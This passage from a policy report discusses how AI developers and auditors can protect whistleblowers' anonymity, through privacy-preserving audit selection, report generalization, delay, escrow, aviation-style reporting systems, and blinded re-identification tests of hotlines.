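The privacy standard keeps t − f at or below δ, so watching the audits can raise the company's chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2. With δ = 0.1, that chance rises from 50% to at most 55%. The possible gain is smaller if the company starts with a firmer opinion. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the report exists, it is already right 90% of the time by assuming there is none, and the audits can raise this to at most 91%.

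That limit is an average over everything the auditor might do. With δ = 0.1, the definition permits a method that exposes the report completely 10% of the time and reveals nothing otherwise. The type of noise that Richter and Kusner use makes such strong evidence very unlikely, but a reporter should ask both what δ is and how an auditor randomizes its choices.

### Why simple randomization is not enough

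An auditor that ignored privacy would audit the team with the most reports. If there were ten teams and no other reports, a single report would raise a team's chance of being audited from 10% to 100%.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) had earlier proposed deliberately weakening this link. It models a wrongdoer who threatens to retaliate against a potential whistleblower if the authorities intervene. When the authorities respond too closely to reports, the wrongdoer can infer from each intervention who has reported, and can then aim threats so well that people stop reporting.

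The simplest remedy is randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. With probability p, the auditor ignores the reports and picks a target at random. Otherwise, it picks the target with the most reports.

Richter and Kusner prove that choosing audits this way barely improves on chance. With ten targets, one report can raise a team's chance of being audited by (1 − p) × 9/10, where p is the probability that the auditor chooses at random. If δ, the largest increase allowed, is 0.1, p must be at least 8/9. The auditor then picks the wrong target at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it ignores the reports. The auditor does no better when one team has fifty reports and the others have none.

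Randomization has been more useful in surveys. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested it at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, they surveyed 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors, randomly assigning some to answer directly and others to a system that automatically recorded a random share of responses as complaints. Any worker with a complaint on record could then blame the system. Compared with direct answers, this method raised reporting of physical harassment from 1.5% to about 6%, of sexual harassment from 1.8% to about 7%, and of threats from 9.9% to about 14%.

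These results are good evidence that people speak more freely when they can plausibly deny what they said. But a computer can easily add a false "yes" to a survey, whereas a false safety report would need convincing technical details to hide a real one.

### The noisy counter

Richter and Kusner's own method adds randomness to the number of reports instead of the final choice:

1. The auditor starts a counter at zero for each possible target.
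2. Before each decision, it adds any new reports to the counters. Each counter gives a running total with random noise, so a true total of 4 might appear as 11 or −2.
3. The auditor picks the target with the highest noisy total.
4. It restarts that target's counter with fresh noise, on the assumption that the audit has dealt with the earlier reports. The other counters continue.

Each report counts toward only one counter, and only until that counter restarts. The auditor bases audit decisions only on the counter's noisy totals, so if those totals meet the privacy standard, the decisions do too.

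Unlike randomized response, the method lets a large enough lead outweigh the noise. The noise grows slowly, in proportion to √(log T) for T decisions, because the method uses related noise in successive totals. With δ = 0.1, going from 100 to 1,000 decisions increases the basic noise setting by only 14%.

Richter and Kusner tested the method on simulated data with 50 targets and 1,000 decisions. One target received an average of one report per decision, and each of the others received an average of 0.2. The noisy counter usually chose a target with nearly as many pending reports as the target with the most, while randomized response chose targets with far fewer. The comparison somewhat favors the counter, because their version of randomized response followed the reports only about once in 10,000 decisions, less often than their proofs allow. But with 50 targets, even the best version of randomized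 response would be wrong at least 88% of the time.

A bigger concern is that an auditor of AI developers might go months without a report, whereas the simulation produced about eleven per decision. With the simulation's settings, the noise in a team's total can reach a standard deviation of about 13 reports if the team goes long enough without an audit. If one such team had a single report and another had none, the counter would rank the first team higher only 52% of the time, compared with 99.7% if the first team led by fifty reports.

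The privacy standard itself limits how much one report can affect the audits, so a better algorithm could not solve this problem. With ten equally likely targets and δ = 0.1, a lone report of stolen model weights could raise a team's chance of being audited next from 10% to at most 20%. The method therefore suits an auditor that receives many reports about many targets, and is a poor fit for a small AI team in which one person reports one grave danger.

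If the same person files k reports, the company's chance of guessing correctly can rise by up to kδ/2. With δ = 0.1, four reports could raise it from 50% to as much as 70%. To cap it at 55% after four reports, the auditor would have to cut δ to 0.025, which needs about four times as much noise.

The method depends on a trusted auditor and is untested on data from real audits. Richter and Kusner also warn that their guarantee does not cover leaked access logs or audits that focus too narrowly.

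### Routine audits as cover

An auditor can investigate every report and still protect reporters if it also carries out enough routine audits. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance in any quarter that someone has reported a particular team, and that every report leads to an audit. If the team is audited only after a report, an audit proves that somebody reported it. If the team also has a 10% chance of a routine audit each quarter, seeing an audit raises the company's estimate from 5% to 34%. With a 50% chance, the estimate rises to just under 10%. If auditors come every quarter anyway, the estimate stays at 5%.

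Under the NRC's *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002), nuclear inspectors follow up on an allegation much as they would conduct a routine inspection. They start near the alleged problem, but not so near that they appear to be looking for something specific, and examine the surrounding area. If the company asks whether someone has made an allegation, inspectors say they cannot discuss it. This answer protects reporters only if inspectors also give it when no one has made an allegation.

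When inspectors visit the site, they don't bring any documents that might reveal the source's identity. Their inspection report describes the problem without mentioning an allegation. If they need to meet the source away from the site, they use a private or rental car instead of a government one.

For Sam's report, an investigator could request the transcripts of every safety evaluation from the past six months, including the cyberattack test. If the investigator requested only that test, the team would know what the report was about. Reviewing all the transcripts would take longer and leave the investigator with more sensitive material to protect, but it might also show whether the same software had cut off output in other tests.

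Interviews should be similarly broad. NRC inspectors speak to as many people connected with the area as possible, preferably one at a time, and include the source only if a routine inspection would include them. In Sam's case, the investigator could interview all forty people who had access to the evaluation and ask each the same questions. Leaving Sam out could be as revealing as calling Sam in first. Nobody should ask who sent the report, because Sam would then have to lie, admit it or conspicuously refuse to answer.

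Broad interviews can also make a report easier to investigate. If another engineer mentions the missing output without prompting, the investigator can rely on that engineer's account and the transcripts instead of asking Sam for proof. The engineer would then need protection too, since managers might assume that whoever explained the problem also reported it.

These methods cannot hide a distinctive concern. In its 2016 manual on handling allegations, the NRC acknowledges that the people an investigator interviews may be able to guess from the nature of a concern who raised it. Under the manual, if a second employee raises a problem that inspectors are already examining because of an allegation, staff protect the first source by not telling the second that the inspection is related to an allegation.

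Concealing what prompted an investigation also takes time, which an investigator may not have if a dangerous model is about to be released. NRC inspectors are supposed to intervene when they could prevent an immediate hazard, but still without revealing the source.

AI developers are not inspected as regularly as nuclear plants, so a visit from an outside investigator would stand out. The independent evaluators that companies agreed to work with in September 2026 could help conceal that someone had made a report if they examined several teams on every visit, whether or not anyone had reported a problem. A developer's own compliance staff could do the same by reviewing a few randomly chosen evaluations each month and adding any that a reporter had questioned.

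## Generalizing, delaying and pooling reports

The report itself may narrow the list of possible senders to a few people, however carefully an investigator works. A reporter can widen that list by making the report less specific, sending it later, or sealing it until colleagues report the same problem. The recipient then gets less detail or a later warning, and may never see a sealed report.

### One concern at three levels of detail

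Suppose an AI developer runs coding agents on eight computing clusters. Its published safety framework promises that a monitor will always check the agents for unsafe actions. An engineer who learns that someone switched the monitor off could report it in three ways:

- **Detailed:** "From 4 to 15 May the agent monitor was off on the Cedar cluster. The infrastructure lead switched it off to speed up a training run and told the on-call engineers not to log it."
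- **Intermediate:** "In May the company ran coding agents on the Cedar cluster for more than a week without the monitor its safety framework promises."
- **General:** "The company does not always monitor its coding agents as its safety framework promises."

Only the three on-call engineers heard the lead's instruction. Fifteen people, including those three, could see the gap on a dashboard, and about 200 use the agents and might have suspected a problem.

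| Version | People who could have written it | Chance for each, if equally likely | Chance for each on-call engineer, if ten times as likely as anyone else | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3 | 33% | 33% | 12 days on one cluster |
| Intermediate | 15 | 6.7% | 24% | 31 days on one cluster |
| General | 200 | 0.5% | 4.4% | A year on eight clusters |

A regulator loses little with the intermediate version, because the monitor's records for May will show the gap. With the general version, the regulator would have about 94 times as many records to search and, if busy, might not open a case. The engineer should therefore remove details that few people knew and that an investigator can recover from records. The lead's instruction is harder to leave out, because without it the regulator may treat a deliberate act as a technical fault.

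The on-call engineers remain the main suspects even when nothing in the report's text rules out anyone else, because they know more than the other 197 people and have more reason to complain.

Software could estimate how many of a reporter's colleagues match the details in a draft. Krsek et al. recommend explaining such estimates and suggesting edits that preserve the writer's meaning. The tool should run on the reporter's device. Even a well-generalized report may need paraphrasing to hide its author's style.

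A reporter who is unsure how much to include can start with the intermediate version and add details if the recipient needs them, because the reporter can't take back a detail once the recipient has read it.

### Why a minimum group size is not enough

In the late 1990s the computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed a standard called k-anonymity for publishing tables of personal data. Each row must match at least k − 1 others on every detail that could help identify someone, such as age or postcode. Applied to reports, the standard requires that at least k people could have written the text. If k is 15, the intermediate version passes and the detailed one fails.

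The standard fails when everyone in the group shares the trait that the data should hide. Suppose a company writes in its annual summary that six members of a red team used the hotline. Six may meet the company's minimum, but if the team has only six members, their manager will know that all of them reported something.

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a similar problem, in which a professor asks colleagues in an anonymous survey whether to retire. If they all answer yes, the professor knows what each of them thinks. Ayres and Unkovic suggest passing on only a random selection of the answers, and only if enough people reply. A hotline's summary could likewise give a broad range instead of an exact count.

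An employer can also punish a whole group. If it traces a report to a team of fifteen, it could move the entire team off the project without working out which member wrote it.

### Waiting until more people know

Waiting to send a report can increase the number of possible authors without removing any detail. Suppose the three on-call engineers tell their team about the lead's instruction after a week, an incident review reaches 60 people after six weeks, and a company-wide summary reaches 200 after three months. An engineer who waits three months can send the detailed version as one of 200 possible authors, the same number as for the general version in May.

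Delaying a report works only if more people learn the facts in the meantime. The lead told the engineers not to log the gap, so there may never be an incident review where others would learn of it, and the facts a company most wants to hide are likely to spread most slowly. The recipient also must not learn when the reporter wrote. If a hotline receives the report in May and holds it until August but leaves the original date on it, the employer can rule out everyone who learned of the instruction in June.

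A hotline can also hold its reports and release them in batches. The computer scientist David Chaum proposed this for email in 1981, using servers that collect messages and send them on in a different order. A manager then can't identify the sender by checking who was online when a report arrived. If a batch contains several reports, a log showing that someone visited the hotline on Tuesday evening doesn't reveal which report that person sent.

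A safety channel at one developer may receive too few reports for batching to work well. If four reports a year arrive at random times, a given report has a 72% chance of being alone in a monthly batch. The chance falls to 37% for quarterly batches and 2% for yearly ones, but reports wait longer.

Waiting is most dangerous just before a model release. If a company plans to release a model in ten days and its hotline forwards reports every 90 days, a report that arrives at a random point in the cycle has an 11% chance of reaching anyone before the release. The company might also delete useful logs while the report waits. The hotline's operator could instead read every report on arrival and forward urgent ones immediately. An unscheduled delivery would reveal that the reporter wrote recently, but this is a minor drawback if the danger is serious.

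### Sealing a report until others match it

An allegation escrow is a trusted third party that keeps a report sealed until it receives a set number of similar ones. Ayres and Unkovic designed it mainly for sexual harassment, where the first person to accuse someone often faces the worst reaction. Depositors know that nobody will act on their report unless someone else makes a similar complaint. They also don't know whether they are the first, so unless they have colluded, an investigator can be fairly sure that they didn't copy one another.

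Ayres and Unkovic also suggest escrows for whistleblowers, but warn that an escrow can reduce the number of usable complaints. Some people who would have complained openly may instead deposit a report, which may never be matched with another. They therefore want depositors to be able to report alone at any time.

The non-profit Callisto ran an escrow for sexual assault reports at American universities. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites figures from 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average time before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. The fivefold difference probably overstates Callisto's effect, because people who look for a reporting site may already be more willing to report.

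Callisto's 2018 redesign used school geometry to keep reports locked until two concerned the same person (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018, *Callisto*). Software turns the accused person's identifier, such as an email address, into a straight line on a graph. The secret needed to unlock the reports is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each report contributes one point on the line. One report reveals nothing about the secret, because countless lines pass through a single point. Two reports about the same person give two points, and only one line passes through both. For example, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) lie on the line y = 3x + 7, so the secret is 7.

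After a match, an outside lawyer contacts each user and connects them if appropriate. Callisto's staff never hold a key to the accounts, so a court could not make them decrypt one.

Arun and colleagues divide the escrow among several independent organizations, so that nobody can open a report early unless a majority of them help. Each reporter also chooses how many matching reports there must be before theirs is opened. If three people choose 2, 3 and 5, all three reports stay sealed. If a fourth person chooses 3, the escrow opens the reports of those who chose 2, 3 and 3, because three people are now willing to be in a group of three. The report from the person who chose 5 stays sealed.

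An accused manager could file a fake report to find out whether a real one exists. To deter this, Arun and colleagues tie every report to a verified identity, which their escrow reveals to an authority after a match. The escrow also files decoy reports at random times to hide when real ones arrive. Because a match reveals honest reporters' names too, the escrow suits people willing to come forward in a group, not those who want to stay anonymous. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want 50 others to join them, but only fifteen people could have seen the gap in the monitoring example.

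### Psst's safe for technology workers

Psst, which gives AI insiders legal advice, opened its own escrow for technology and government workers in January 2025, TIME reports. Users of its "safe" can get advice at once, wait for a matching deposit, or store a dated record that nobody else can read. They can label a deposit with their organization, department and type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the labels by hand and decrypt the deposits only when the labels seem to match. The lawyers then speak to each person separately, and neither person learns who the other is unless both agree.

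Psst leaves the company name and area of work unencrypted so that its lawyers can find matches. If someone stole the database, those labels could show that a member of a particular small team had a concern.

Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, describes a prototype that would match reports automatically. It splits each encrypted report among independent servers, which release their pieces only when enough reports match. Users also have to show that they work at the company. In one method, they send a grocery list made up by the software from their work email to their personal address, and the mail server's signature shows where they work, as in ZK Email.

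Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. The prototype matches two reports if they have the same company and issue label, and the Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of a label. At an AI developer, that label could match a complaint about the agent monitor with one about an unrelated evaluation. Each person would then be the only one reporting their problem, which the escrow was meant to prevent. Narrower labels avoid this, but if one person labels a gap "monitoring" and another labels the same gap "security", their reports might never match.

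### When only one person has noticed

If n other people have noticed a problem and each deposits a report about it with probability q, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table assumes that q is 5% and that people decide independently.

| Other people who noticed | Chance of at least one match | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 51% | 15% |
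| 50 | 92% | 72% |

If the on-call engineer reports the lead's instruction, only two colleagues could file a matching report, so the escrow would probably keep the engineer's report sealed. A researcher who finds a flaw by rerunning a test alone would never get a match. The reporter may feel that they have done their duty even though the recipient has received nothing. A reporter who uses an escrow should therefore set a date for reporting alone if no match arrives.

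A successful match also gives the employer more reason to suspect each person. If it learns that three of fifteen people complained, the average chance that any given person did is 20%, compared with 6.7% for a single report. But three consistent accounts are harder to dismiss as one person's grudge.

### How aviation removes names

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting safety reports and publishing their lessons without names. NASA's *ASRS* traces the system to December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

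The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) realized that pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without naming the reporter.
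2. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of reporting, and deletes its own record of the name.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event, add selected ones to a public database without identifying details, and destroy the originals.

The report thus starts out confidential and becomes anonymous. The return slip is usually in the mail within 72 hours, according to Flying, an aviation magazine. Investigators can ask questions while the reporter's memory is fresh, and the name will no longer be on file if a court demands it a year later.

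By the end of 2023 the system had received over two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. When the total stood at 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never exposed a reporter's identity. However, NASA might not hear about it if a colleague recognized an incident in the database and worked out who had reported it.

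The FAA also waives fines and license suspensions for pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days, have a clean record for the past five years and were not involved in a crime or an accident. In October 2026 the FAA extended protection to some safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### What differs at a handful of AI developers

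In 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimated that the aviation reporting system would receive about 126,000 reports a year. Hundreds of pilots may have seen the same confusing runway marking, so a published warning about it doesn't reveal who reported it. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If a bulletin mentioned that one of them had switched off its agent monitor, that company would recognize itself immediately and could start looking for the reporter among its fifteen suspects.

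Airlines forward about 85% of the aviation reports from their own reporting programs, so most reporters have already trusted their employer with the report. Many also describe their own mistakes, and the FAA's waiver rewards them for reporting. An engineer who reports a manager's deliberate decision mainly fears dismissal, which the waiver does not cover. NASA's railroad reporting system comes closer to addressing that fear, because agreements between the railroads and their regulator also protect reporters from punishment at work. AI developers could sign similar agreements.

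An independent body could collect reports from all the developers, question reporters briefly, delete their names, and publish a lesson once the same fault had appeared at several developers, so that the lesson would not point to any one of them. Until then, if a report said that one developer had switched off a monitor, the body could privately warn the others to check theirs without mentioning that anyone had switched one off.

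If a recipient cannot act without a fact that only three people know, none of these methods will let the reporter include it now and remain hard to identify. In other cases, the best method depends on how urgent the concern is and how many people share it.

| Concern | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger, or a release within days | Send an intermediate version at once | A batch or a match could come too late |
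| A fault that only the reporter has found | Generalize, preferably with a lawyer's help | Nobody else can match it |
| A practice many staff have seen, such as pressure to shorten tests | Pool, with a date for reporting alone | A match is likely, and several reports show a pattern |
| A past event that the company is about to review widely | Wait for the review, then report in detail | Many more people will soon know the facts |
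| A mistake that other developers could repeat | Report to an independent body that deletes names and publishes lessons | Other companies can fix the fault without knowing where it first appeared |

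## How auditors can test a claim of anonymity

Reporters can generalize, delay or pool their reports, but they cannot inspect the channel that carries them. An outside auditor can inspect it, and can test the developer's claim of anonymity if the claim is precise enough. "Our hotline is anonymous" is too vague, so the auditor first has to break it into statements that a test could prove false, each about a particular adversary.

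The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, data meant to be anonymous also needs a separate assessment for each organization that might identify someone.

| Statement to test | Adversary | What the adversary can see | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotline company deletes network addresses and phone numbers within 24 hours | Hotline company | Its servers, firewall, phone system and backups | An older address or number from a test report |
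| The security team cannot tell who used the form on a personal device | Security team | Network, laptop, login and badge records | A record connecting a test report to its sender |
| The employer cannot get connection data from the hotline company | Both companies together | Administrator settings, data exports and the contract | A setting, export or clause that allows it |
| A manager who reads the case summary can only guess who wrote the report | Manager | The summary, a staff list and knowledge of the team | More correct guesses than chance would explain |
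| Nobody searched for a reporter in the past year | Security team and executives | Search tools and staff records | A search aimed at a reporter |

The second statement covers only personal devices. Few companies could truthfully make the same claim about the laptops they issue, and a developer that can't should tell its staff.

### Marked test reports

The auditor should first check that the channel works. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, sent four invented inquiries about misconduct to each of nearly 250 firms. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong page, although more than 90% answered promptly. Soltes tested whether hotlines respond, not whether they protect anonymity, but an auditor can use the same method to find out what a channel records.

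To trace the data, the auditor puts a unique mark in each test report, such as the invented project name "Heron 4471". The auditor also records when the report was sent and from which device, network address or phone number, and attaches a file that lists an invented person as its last editor. A useful set of tests would include reports sent from a company laptop, a company phone, a personal laptop at home and a personal laptop using Tor, as well as calls from company and personal phones. The reports should not describe anything a real employee might be blamed for.

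The auditor then searches for traces of each report. Searching for "Heron 4471" finds copies of the text, but some of the most dangerous records contain none of that text. A firewall log may hold only an address and a time, so the auditor must also search for those, the phone number, the device's identifier and the name of the invented editor. At the developer, the search covers the network, laptop monitoring software, login system, email, chat and internal AI tools. At the hotline company, it covers the web server, firewall, phone system, backups and any subcontractor that transcribes or translates reports.

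Finding no trace of a test report is weak evidence of anonymity unless the search would have found a trace if one existed. The auditor can check this by visiting an ordinary website from the same company laptop a minute before sending the report. If the logs don't show that visit either, they are incomplete or the auditor searched them badly. To test whether the hotline company deletes its data, the auditor should search again after the promised deletion date and include a restored backup.

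The auditor must search only for the test devices at the times of the tests. Asking for a list of everyone who visited the hotline's website in March, for example, would create a list of suspects that an employer could use.

### Settings, searches and past cases

Test reports show how the channel treated a few messages in one month, but the auditor also needs to know how easily that treatment could change. The auditor checks the settings that can expose reporters, such as mandatory fields and single sign-on, and finds out who can turn on logging and whether anyone else would notice. The auditor also compares the age of the oldest report in the system with the promised retention period. Finally, the auditor should list every account that can open a report, including those held by administrators, the hotline company's support staff and people who have moved to other jobs.

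The contract should forbid the hotline company from giving connection data to the employer, even on request, and allow the auditor to inspect subcontractors. The EDPB accepts that contracts can help restrict access to data, but not that a contract alone makes data anonymous. A good clause is therefore most useful when the marked reports have shown that the hotline company holds little data that it could hand over.

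Next, the auditor reads the log of searches by security staff. Any search made soon after a report needs an explanation if it involved the hotline's website, a phrase from the report or the few people who knew the facts. To check whether the log is complete, the auditor can ask an investigator to run three harmless searches with different tools and see whether all three appear. If the company keeps no log, the auditor should conclude that nobody can test the statement, and should not write "We found no improper searches", which would be true but misleading.

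Past case files show what compliance staff did with real reports. The auditor should read a sample on site, without copying the files or trying to identify who wrote the reports. For each case, the auditor notes whether a manager outside the compliance team received the report's original wording, an attachment with its metadata, the exact time the report arrived or a fact that few people knew.

Quarterly reports need checking as well, since even a count of cases can expose everyone on a small team.

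### A blinded re-identification exercise

These checks do not measure how well somebody could guess the author from the report itself. *No Intruder, no Validity* (2021) argues that an anonymized text should be tested by having a person try to identify whoever it describes, and that the anonymization has failed if the attempt succeeds.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a "motivated intruder" test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone. They can use the internet, public records and AI chatbots, and question people who may know more. An organization may run the test itself, hire outsiders or do both.

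*No Intruder, no Validity* describes a version of the motivated intruder test in which the intruder has no privileged information. A workplace hotline would pass that version too easily, because a manager trying to identify a reporter has a great deal of privileged information. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), however, tells organizations to consider what an intruder already knows.

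In *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013) found that volunteers trying to identify people in unpublished census tables relied mostly on personal knowledge. The 18 volunteers, nearly all staff of Britain's statistics office, had about three and a half hours each. The office had partly protected the tables by swapping the records of some similar households between areas. The volunteers made more than 50 claims to have identified someone, and all but one concerned people they knew. They were right in 61% of claims about themselves or their families and 36% of claims about neighbors. The only claim that started from information on the internet was wrong. An audit that used only outside hackers could therefore make a hotline seem safer than it is.

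At an AI developer, the exercise could work like this:

1. The auditor recruits volunteers and forms groups of ten people who do similar work.
2. Each group receives documents about an invented safety problem. The auditor spreads the facts among the ten as a real project would, so that some know more than others.
3. All ten write a report. The auditor picks one at random and sends it through the real channel, where compliance staff handle it in the usual way. One senior person there knows it is a test and can stop it from going too far.
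4. A separate team tries to identify the author. It includes someone who knows the company well, such as a former manager, and it uses a language model. The team first sees only the case summary. It then receives a staff list and writing samples, and finally the logs that the adversary in the claim could see.
5. At each stage, the team gives every member of the group a probability of being the author and marks the passages that influenced it most. Only the auditor knows the right answer.

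If the team succeeds much more often once it receives the logs, the developer should fix its logging. If the team already succeeds with only the summary, the compliance staff are passing on too much. The marked passages show which details to remove. *Textwash* (2022) also asked the 366 people who judged its anonymized descriptions which part of a text had revealed the person's identity.

The auditor should include a few reports by people outside the group and let the team answer "none of these". This measures how often the team would accuse an innocent person.

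A re-identification exercise without a language model would underestimate the risk. In *Man vs the machine* (2023), a GPT-3.5 model was better than human intruders at recognizing each of twenty celebrities from anonymized descriptions. Much stronger models are now available. When Desai and colleagues gave one of them a list of reviewers, it chose the right author for 76% of peer reviews.

### What twenty guesses can show

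Because the auditor picks each author at random, a team that ignored the report would be right one time in ten, however it chose. Carey and colleagues use the same baseline of 1/n for an attacker who always gives the same answer. Suppose the team makes one guess for each of twenty groups and gets six right. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is:

Σ C(20, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9²⁰⁻ⁱ = 1.1%

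The sum runs from i = 6 to i = 20, and C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 guesses are right. A result this unlikely is good evidence that something in the report, the staff list or the logs can be used to identify authors.

A low score is harder to interpret. If the team gets none right, its true success rate r could still be well above zero. The highest rate that the auditor cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce twenty wrong guesses 5% of the time:

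(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, so r = 14%

| Correct guesses out of 20 | Probability of doing at least this well by chance | Highest true rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% |
| 4 | 13% | 40% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 51% |

Two correct guesses are what chance would produce on average, yet the team might still be able to identify 28% of authors. Twenty groups are too few to detect a moderate problem reliably. A team with a true success rate of 30%, three times the rate of chance, would still have a 42% probability of getting fewer than six right. With 100 groups, the equivalent threshold would be 18 correct guesses, and the exercise would detect such a team more than 99% of the time.

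But 100 separate groups of ten would need 1,000 volunteers, and even twenty groups would need 200. A smaller developer would have to use the same people repeatedly, so the guesses would no longer be independent. Once the team has learned how one volunteer writes, it may recognize that person every time.

An average can also hide one person who is very easy to identify. The EDPB considers a technique successful even if it works against only one individual in a large dataset. Suppose twenty volunteers each write three of the reports that the team sees, and the team identifies one of them all three times. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.1³, or 0.1%, for a particular volunteer and about 2% for at least one of the twenty. The auditor should report such a result even if the overall score looks like chance.

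The probability the team assigns to each candidate matters, as well as its first choice. Regulators tend to discount weakly supported guesses. The ICO, for example, does not treat an educated guess as a data protection risk, even if it is correct. That standard may be sensible for privacy law, but it is too lenient for a reporting channel, because an employer can act on a suspicion. If the team repeatedly gives the true author a 40% probability, that person is in danger even when the team ranks someone else first.

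People can also be overconfident. Tudor and colleagues found that the volunteers in the census test were right in only 47% of the claims they made with at least 80% confidence. The auditor should compare the team's stated probabilities with its results, since an overconfident investigator could harm innocent colleagues.

The auditor and the developer need to agree on a limit for the share of people identified before the test begins, or the developer may decide afterward that any result is acceptable. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) set their limit in advance in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. They tested anonymized searches that the EU requires Google to share with rival search engines. They targeted 98,501 real people, such as conference speakers or athletes, built profiles from public sources and looked for their searches in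 the data. Google's staff checked the suspected matches. The researchers identified 0.094% of their targets, below their limit of 0.47%. Each verified match cost an average of €105, or three hours' work.

A limit of 0.47% would make no sense for a group of ten, where a blind guess succeeds 10% of the time. But the method d'Entremont and colleagues used to calculate it is useful. They assumed that five independent teams might attack the data, and worked out how rarely any one of them would have to succeed. A manager, an executive and the security team may all try to identify a reporter, so one failed attempt in an audit is not enough to support a claim of anonymity.

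### Protecting the people in the test

The auditor should never ask the team to identify the author of a real report, however old. A correct guess would expose someone the company had promised to keep anonymous, and a wrong one could put a colleague under suspicion.

All ten people in each group have to consent, including the nine whose reports the auditor does not send, because the team studies everyone's writing and possibly their logs. Managers should not recruit participants, since refusing might look suspicious, and should not learn who took part. A research ethics board can review the plan, as one did for the search-data test, and staff representatives could too. The ICO suggests consulting trade unions or similar groups about the consequences of identification.

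By the end of the exercise, the team has a working system for recognizing how the developer's staff write. If that system stayed on the developer's computers, the developer's security team could use it on the next real report. The team running the exercise should therefore work on the auditor's offline machines, with a model that runs locally, and delete the writing samples, prompts and guesses afterward. Tudor and colleagues locked away their volunteers' notebooks, chained the laptops to desks and wiped the data after each session. They also left some exact figures out of their paper to protect the volunteers.

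The developer should receive only totals, because a list of the staff who are easiest to identify would help anyone looking for a reporter. The auditor can privately tell each volunteer how often the team identified them, which may be useful if they need to make a real report. The auditor's final working papers should contain counts and settings but no names or quotations, so that a hacker or a court could learn little from them.

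### What a test cannot establish

Auditors cannot predict what executives will do after an audit. A new chief executive could order a search for the person who made a report only a week later. Some searches also leave no trace in the systems auditors examine. At Barclays, investigators worked from the postage on an envelope, so a log of computer searches might not have shown their work.

Auditors also cannot test for suspicions that nobody has written down. Colleagues may already suspect someone who has argued about a real problem for months, but the blinded exercise uses an invented problem that nobody has argued about. The exercise therefore probably underestimates the risk to people who have already spoken up.

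Test results also go out of date. The ICO describes a public authority that answered the same request for statistics three years running and refused in the fourth. By then, fewer people were in the program, more information about it was public, and a high-profile event had given others a motive to identify the participants. A developer should repeat the test if a reorganization cuts a safety team from fifteen people to six, or if a much better language model appears.

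A developer could copy the audit timetable in the European Commission's rules for the Google search data. According to d'Entremont and colleagues, a search company needs an independent assurance report before it receives any data, another within six months to show that its safeguards work in practice, and one every year after that. The Commission can demand an extra report at any time, and a search company that changes ownership needs a new initial report. A developer should also need a new initial report when it changes the company that runs its reporting hotline.

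### How existing certificates compare

Many software companies offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their controls over security and sometimes privacy or confidentiality. A Type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. Either is useful evidence that a hotline company manages its systems carefully.

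A hotline company's customer is the employer. The company could log every reporter's address, give it to the employer, and still receive a good SOC 2 report because it handled the data as their contract requires. Good security practice also calls for monitoring systems for intruders, which usually means keeping logs, and those logs can make reporters easier to trace.

In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a system. They may find a flaw that would let a stranger read reports, but they don't usually examine what authorized staff can look up. Nyffenegger and colleagues compare attempts to identify people in anonymized court rulings to penetration tests, and a developer could ask its testers to also try to identify the people who filed reports. Audits of open-source programs such as SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks examine the code, not the operator's other equipment or its staff.

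Ordinary company audits are unlikely to test a claim of anonymity. Soltes notes that auditors reviewing a company's internal controls have not traditionally checked whether its hotline works, and that regulators have not historically checked either. He suggests that the FBI could test hotlines by calling them.

As far as is publicly known, no major AI developer has had the anonymity of its reporting channel tested in these ways. OpenAI's assurance about metadata is specific enough to test, but neither OpenAI nor its apparent hotline supplier has published a test of it.

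### A model finding

An auditor's published finding should give a separate verdict for each adversary, so that staff can tell when the channel protects them. The following example concerns an invented developer:

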